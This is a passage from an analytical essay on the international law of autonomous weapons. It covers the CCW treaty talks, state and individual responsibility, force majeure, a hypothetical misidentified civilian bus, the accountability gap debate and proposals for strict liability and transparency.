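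The two positions still conflict somewhat. Melzer had warned that legal uncertainty, together with the spread of drones and secrecy about their use, could destabilise international security, and it is odd to call the law adequate if it leaves so much uncertain. The 2013 plan also covered development and proliferation, whereas existing humanitarian law, apart from the duty to review new weapons, mostly concerns how weapons are used. Docherty wanted a treaty partly to cover development and production, and on that point the 2013 study supports her position better than it supports the 2014 talk.

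Waxman went further than Melzer is known to have gone, calling a ban "not only unnecessary, but inappropriate", partly because autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people. Sassòli said that existing law must be interpreted to fit the new weapons, and added that computers do not commit rape. Heather Roff of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of such weapons, replied that rape in war is often state policy, in which case removing soldiers' emotions would not prevent it. Her reply also applies to Melzer's hope for fewer abuses driven by emotion, since a government could use machines to commit atrocities that soldiers might refuse to commit.

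Pakistan thought it "highly debatable" to apply the same principles to what it called "a killing machine". Belarus also objected to the panel's reasoning, arguing that if the existence of relevant law were enough, states could disband the Conference on Disarmament and simply obey the rules they had. The objection has merit. States have often banned particular weapons to which general rules already applied, because a specific ban leaves less to argue about.

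### The demand for a treaty in 2026

The French chair's report on the 2014 meeting listed four ways forward: exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research, and a pre-emptive ban. Melzer's proposal was close to the second. Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called explicitly for a ban. Austria proposed a moratorium on testing and development, and France objected that this would hamper civilian research. In November 2014 the CCW's members agreed only to meet for another five days the following April.

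The ICRC mostly asked questions in 2014, but since May 2021 it has called for new binding rules. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants binding limits on targets, area, duration and situations of use, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

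The ban on unpredictable weapons would largely spell out the existing rule against indiscriminate ones, and it fits Melzer's 2013 reasoning. The ban on targeting people goes beyond that reasoning, because his test would allow a machine that could reliably recognise combatants and spare the wounded. Among existing weapons, C-RAM could still shoot down mortar shells under limits, but the SGR-1 could not fire at people in its automatic mode. The ICRC adopted this position the year before Melzer returned to work there.

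The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has moved closer to the same structure. In 2014 it wanted a single ban on fully autonomous weapons. It now asks for a treaty that would prohibit systems that target people or cannot operate under meaningful human control, and regulate the others. It has also pressed states to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026, the UN Secretary-General's deadline, and pointed to a General Assembly resolution, supported by 161 states, that urged the CCW's experts to finish their work.

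The experts finished on 5 September 2026, after three years. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that the final report was "significantly watered down", though a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. On 21 November, the CCW's members agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but states left open whether it will be legally binding. The same article reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

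In 2013, Melzer left open the same choice between a binding agreement and a code of conduct, and wanted consensus to come before either. The CCW has taken thirteen years to agree to begin drafting. Because it decides by consensus, the United States or Russia could still keep the result non-binding.

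## Who answers for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon

In chapter 4 of his 2013 study, Melzer argued that a state remains legally responsible for what its robotic weapons do, however autonomous they become. He was less sure about individual responsibility, and conceded that sometimes there may be nobody to convict. Critics of autonomous weapons use that possibility as one of their main arguments for a ban.

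### When an attack is the state's act

Melzer relied on the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state answers for its soldiers, police and intelligence officers, and for anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, such as some private military contractors. It still answers for an officer who disobeys orders while acting in an official capacity. A stricter rule applies in wars between states, where a state answers even for what members of its armed forces do outside their official role. Melzer concluded that in principle every military operation on a state's behalf is attributable to it.

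A state can also be responsible for helping another state to act unlawfully. The assisting state must know the facts that make the other state's conduct unlawful, but it need not know that the conduct is unlawful. It must also intend its help to facilitate that conduct, and the help must contribute significantly, though it need not be indispensable. Melzer gave the example of a state that supplies personnel, logistics or targeting intelligence for drone attacks widely thought to be unlawful. If the violations are serious, the assisting soldiers may also face prosecution.

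Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies the same rule to American aid to Israel. To her, the aid seems to meet the rule's conditions, because official reports on Israeli violations, some involving AI, allowed Washington to know about them. Her argument covers military AI in general, and the rule would be harder to apply to a weapon that selects its own targets. If the weapon's errors surprise even the army using it, a court could hardly find that the ally that supplied it knew of them.

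Zigane also considers armed groups that use AI weapons supplied by a state. The International Court of Justice asks whether the state directed or enforced the violations themselves. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control", meaning a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. Zigane prefers this looser test because opaque software makes it very hard to prove that a state directed specific violations. But the Court rejected the looser test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, so adopting it would require a change in the law.

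### Force majeure

Force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. For example, a storm may force a military aircraft into a neighbour's airspace. Melzer expected that states might be tempted to plead force majeure when a robot unexpectedly attacked civilians.

Melzer ruled out most pleas of force majeure. A state cannot rely on force majeure if its own neglect caused the harm, if it consciously accepted the risk, or if it failed to expect a malfunction that it could reasonably have foreseen from the system's capabilities and limitations. This probably excludes most recognition errors, since armies know that recognition software sometimes makes them.

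Melzer thought a state might avoid responsibility in limited cases where it had "unwittingly contributed" to a malfunction through something it did in good faith. This might include an unforeseen flaw in a robot's design or programming. But the cause must normally be external to the state, and he denied that autonomy could make a weapon an independent external entity. Malicious hacking would fit this requirement better. He did not settle whether a flaw in the state's own software could ever meet it.

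Force majeure might not excuse a state whose autonomous weapon unlawfully attacks civilians. It can never excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, and Melzer thought that these norms arguably include the right to life and the principle of distinction. Even if the plea succeeded, the state might still owe compensation for material loss.

### Investigation, compensation and the courts

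Human rights bodies have held that states must investigate their agents' use of lethal force, in war and peace, and that failing to do so can itself violate the right to life. An investigation must be prompt, thorough and impartial, and the investigators must be independent of the people they investigate. The public must be able to scrutinise the results to some degree, and the investigation must always involve the victim's next of kin.

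Melzer thought a strike on an undisputed military target needs a full investigation only if something, such as heavy civilian harm, raises doubts about its legality, because the law presumes that direct attacks on members of armed forces or organised armed groups are lawful. But he wanted an investigation every time a state killed someone merely suspected of being a "terrorist" or "militant". By the same reasoning, a state would have to investigate whenever an autonomous weapon killed a person whose status was in doubt.

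No treaty requires states to record everyone they kill. The lawyers Susan Breau and Rachel Joyce argued that existing duties towards the dead and missing, taken together, oblige every party to a conflict to record every civilian casualty, and Melzer found their argument persuasive. He added that it was hard to see how states could investigate suspicious killings without a complete record of the civilian and combatant dead.

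A state that has broken the law must make reparation, even if no treaty requires it. This may mean restoring what the victims lost, paying for physical or mental harm and lost earnings, providing rehabilitation, or guaranteeing that the violation will not happen again.

Melzer expected national courts to do most of the work and international bodies to step in when they failed. He described three routes:

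- The International Criminal Court can try individuals for war crimes if the accused is a national of a member state, the crime took place on a member's territory, or the UN Security Council refers the situation. National courts must also be unwilling or unable to act.
- The International Court of Justice can decide disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. It can also give advisory opinions, like the one on nuclear weapons.
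- Human rights bodies can hear complaints from victims. The European Court of Human Rights has already ruled on attacks by military aircraft in civil conflicts.

Victims of drone attacks abroad may not succeed by the last route, because they must first show that the attacking state's human rights obligations extended to them. So a state may owe compensation to a family that has no court in which to claim it.

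### A civilian bus

In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) distinguish state responsibility from criminal responsibility. A state is responsible when any of its agents breaches any rule of humanitarian law that binds the state, even if nobody has committed a crime. Criminal law covers only certain serious violations, and a prosecutor must prove the accused's state of mind, such as an intent to attack protected people or knowledge that an attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

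Suppose an army uses an autonomous weapon to destroy troop carriers on a stretch of road over a six-hour period. A colonel approves the mission, and a sergeant enters the target area into the system and launches the weapon. A programmer at a private company wrote the software that recognises vehicles. A bus taking farm workers home comes down the road, with steel plates over its windows because of the shelling. The software classifies the bus as a troop carrier, and the weapon kills nineteen people.

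The attack is the state's act because its soldiers launched the weapon, regardless of who wrote the software. If nobody checked whether buses still used the road, the state is probably also responsible for failing to take feasible precautions. Force majeure would be a poor defence, since anyone could foresee that software might confuse an armoured bus with an armoured carrier. The state would have to investigate the deaths and compensate the families.

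The colonel is a harder case. If she knew that the bus was coming and launched the weapon to kill its passengers, she committed a war crime. If she had only read a test report saying that the software mistook one bus in fifty for a troop carrier, and launched the weapon anyway, she might have been reckless, but lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Bo and colleagues add that the war crime of indiscriminate attack has no international definition and that failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime. If the tests had shown no such error, she would almost certainly be innocent.

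The sergeant did not choose the target, and he carried out an order that looked lawful. He could be guilty if he had a live picture and an abort button, recognised the passengers and deliberately let the attack continue. He would have a good defence if he had only a few seconds to look.

A programmer who deliberately made the software attack buses could be guilty of taking part in a war crime. One who merely left armoured buses out of the training images was at most careless, and would be very unlikely to face an international war crimes charge. In a real project, many people would collect the images, test the software and buy the weapon. Bo and colleagues warn that it may be hard to establish who breached which duty, and that opaque software makes evidence harder to assess. But an autonomous weapon may keep digital logs of what its sensors detected and who set its limits, which could make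 an investigation easier.

### The responsibility gap

Docherty described this problem for Human Rights Watch in Geneva on 15 May 2014, at the session where Melzer gave his second talk. In her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*, she accepted that a court could presumably convict someone who intentionally used an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime. She thought it more likely that a robot would commit an unlawful act that nobody expected, and argued that everyone might then escape liability.

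Docherty says punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Some writers have suggested permanently deactivating the robot as a kind of capital punishment. The lawyer Paola Gaeta questioned the rationale for this, according to Digital Watch's *Killer robots in the battlefield and the alleged accountability gap*.

The commander would escape responsibility because the doctrine of command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons. Heather Roff set out the doctrine's conditions the same day in a statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2014). A commander must have effective control over subordinates, must know or have reason to know of their crimes, and must fail to prevent or punish them. Roff argued that nobody can have effective control over a system that learns and behaves unpredictably, and asked what it would mean to punish a weapon.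 In any case, the doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, and does not connect commanders directly to their weapons.

Suing the programmer or manufacturer would probably fail too. Docherty said that American defence contractors are generally immune from claims for harm their products cause, and that many victims of war could not afford to sue or reach a court. She concluded that the weapons would create a "potentially insurmountable accountability gap", which would weaken deterrence and deny victims the satisfaction of seeing someone held responsible for their suffering.

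According to Wareham, Thilo Marauhn said in his presentation that accountability is mainly a matter of command and control, and that the decisive moment for establishing it is "the launching of the attack". Programmers, commanders and civilian supervisors would therefore still be legally accountable. Acheson (2014) reports in *Meaningful deliberation* that the American delegation and Matthew Waxman made the similar point that commanders judge the operational context and decide to deploy the weapon.

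David Akerson, replying in a second statement by ICRAC (2014), agreed that the release of the weapon could be the moment for establishing accountability, but said that further decisions would follow the last human one. The people who launch the weapon cannot anticipate every situation it will meet or predict its behaviour, even if it works as programmed. He added that software engineers were increasingly automating the writing of code, so humans might not even write the program. He asked whether this meant that humans were gradually handing control and responsibility to machines.

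Marauhn's answer identifies the people whose conduct a court should examine, but does not show that they are guilty. In the bus case, the colonel launched the attack, but a court would still have to decide what she knew at the time. Akerson's reply goes too far if it means that responsibility passes to the machine, since nobody holds a mine responsible when it explodes long after the soldiers who laid it have left.

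The gap is also narrower than Docherty suggested, because existing law may already forbid the use of an unpredictable weapon, which the ICRC calls "tantamount to blind firing". A commander who knew the weapon was unpredictable could not claim to be surprised when it hit civilians, though the disputes over recklessness might still prevent a conviction. The gap is clearest when a weapon reliable enough to use lawfully makes a rare, unexpected mistake.

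The ICRC sided with Marauhn on timing in a position paper of October 2025, which it reissued in 2026. It treats an attack as starting when a human activates the weapon, and says that humans "remain accountable" for judging whether the attack is lawful. But it expressly leaves out of the paper the question of whether anyone could hold users to account for the harm. An earlier post on the ICRC's blog addressed that question and described two options. States could accept that nobody would bear criminal responsibility and rely on state responsibility, or they could make negligence an international crime, much as many countries punish negligent homicide.

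### Liability without fault

Robin Geiss, then a professor at the University of Glasgow, argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016) that state responsibility can fill much of the gap, but that it can be difficult to show that a state broke a rule. He agreed with Melzer that attribution is straightforward, because everything a robot does is attributable to the state whose soldier deployed it. But while some rules are broken whenever the forbidden result occurs, others require intent, recklessness or negligence, and Geiss thought it was unsettled which rules belong to which group. If the army in the bus case had tested the weapon properly and checked the road, a court might find that the state broke no rule.

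Melzer's discussion of force majeure does not solve this problem, because a state needs an excuse only after someone has shown a breach. The law also tolerates honest and reasonable mistakes, so a state could argue that the nineteen deaths were an error and not a violation.

Geiss proposed two remedies that states could agree to, and he thought they should complement each other. Under strict liability, a state would pay without any proof of fault. Under a presumption of fault, a state would be held at fault unless it proved otherwise. Strict liability has a precedent in outer space treaties, which make a state pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground even if nobody was careless. Geiss thought it fair that a state that gains from a risky technology should also pay when things go wrong. He admitted that the idea needed more work for weapons, which are meant to cause damage.

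Geiss's other remedy was to specify what states must do to reduce the risk before they deploy a weapon. They might have to monitor it in real time, fit an automatic shut-off, or program it to check a target twice or fire only after the other side has fired. The duties would be light in an area without people and very strict in a city. A state that neglected them would be responsible for the neglect, so victims would not have to prove exactly why the software failed. Geiss considered this better than banning the weapons or accepting whatever risk remained after a legal review.

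In Melzer's account, an attack is attributable to the state even if a machine chose the target, and the state can rarely excuse the machine's error as an event beyond its control. The account leaves open whether an unexpected error breaches the law, and it does not identify a guilty individual. Melzer acknowledged the lack of a culprit, but replied that it "is not robot-specific" and can arise with any malfunctioning weapon or machine. The comparison is fair for a missile that veers off course but less convincing for a weapon that works as designed and still picks the wrong target, which could happen more often as armies delegate more choices to machines. Melzer also listed the effect of robotic autonomy on the responsibility of states and individuals as an unresolved legal question.

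How much it matters if no one can be convicted for an unlawful attack depends on the purpose of accountability. A state can still compensate the victims' families and change its procedures. But in a 2016 statement, Docherty described individual responsibility for violations as a fundamental principle of international law, and state compensation would not satisfy that principle.

### Transparency and independent oversight

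State responsibility has little practical effect if the state can keep the facts secret. Melzer therefore wanted the EU and its member states to follow the same standards of openness he urged them to promote abroad, including when they helped other states use unmanned weapons. At a minimum, the legal standards had to be clear and open to public scrutiny, and a domestic body independent of the executive had to be able to review alleged violations. He accepted that governments could withhold some information from the public for security reasons, but not that they could use secrecy to avoid democratic control or judicial oversight.

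His reason was the rule of law, which he took to mean that governments must use their power under clear, legitimate and enforceable rules. Someone must also be able to check whether the government follows those rules. He thought this especially important when states kill people as a matter of foreign policy. Criticism of the American drone programme's secrecy prompted senior officials to explain its legal basis and procedures in public, but their speeches did not let outsiders check whether a particular strike had followed the rules.

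Other states could also apply pressure. Zigane points out that the fundamental rules of humanitarian law are owed to all states, so any state may invoke another's responsibility for breaking them and respond with lawful measures, such as suspending exports of autonomous weapons or their components. She finds that states have been reluctant to do this because of their alliances and their income from arms sales. The families of the people on the bus would therefore depend mainly on the state that launched the weapon, which would hold the logs and test reports. An independent reviewer would need both to establish whether the army could have foreseen the mistake.
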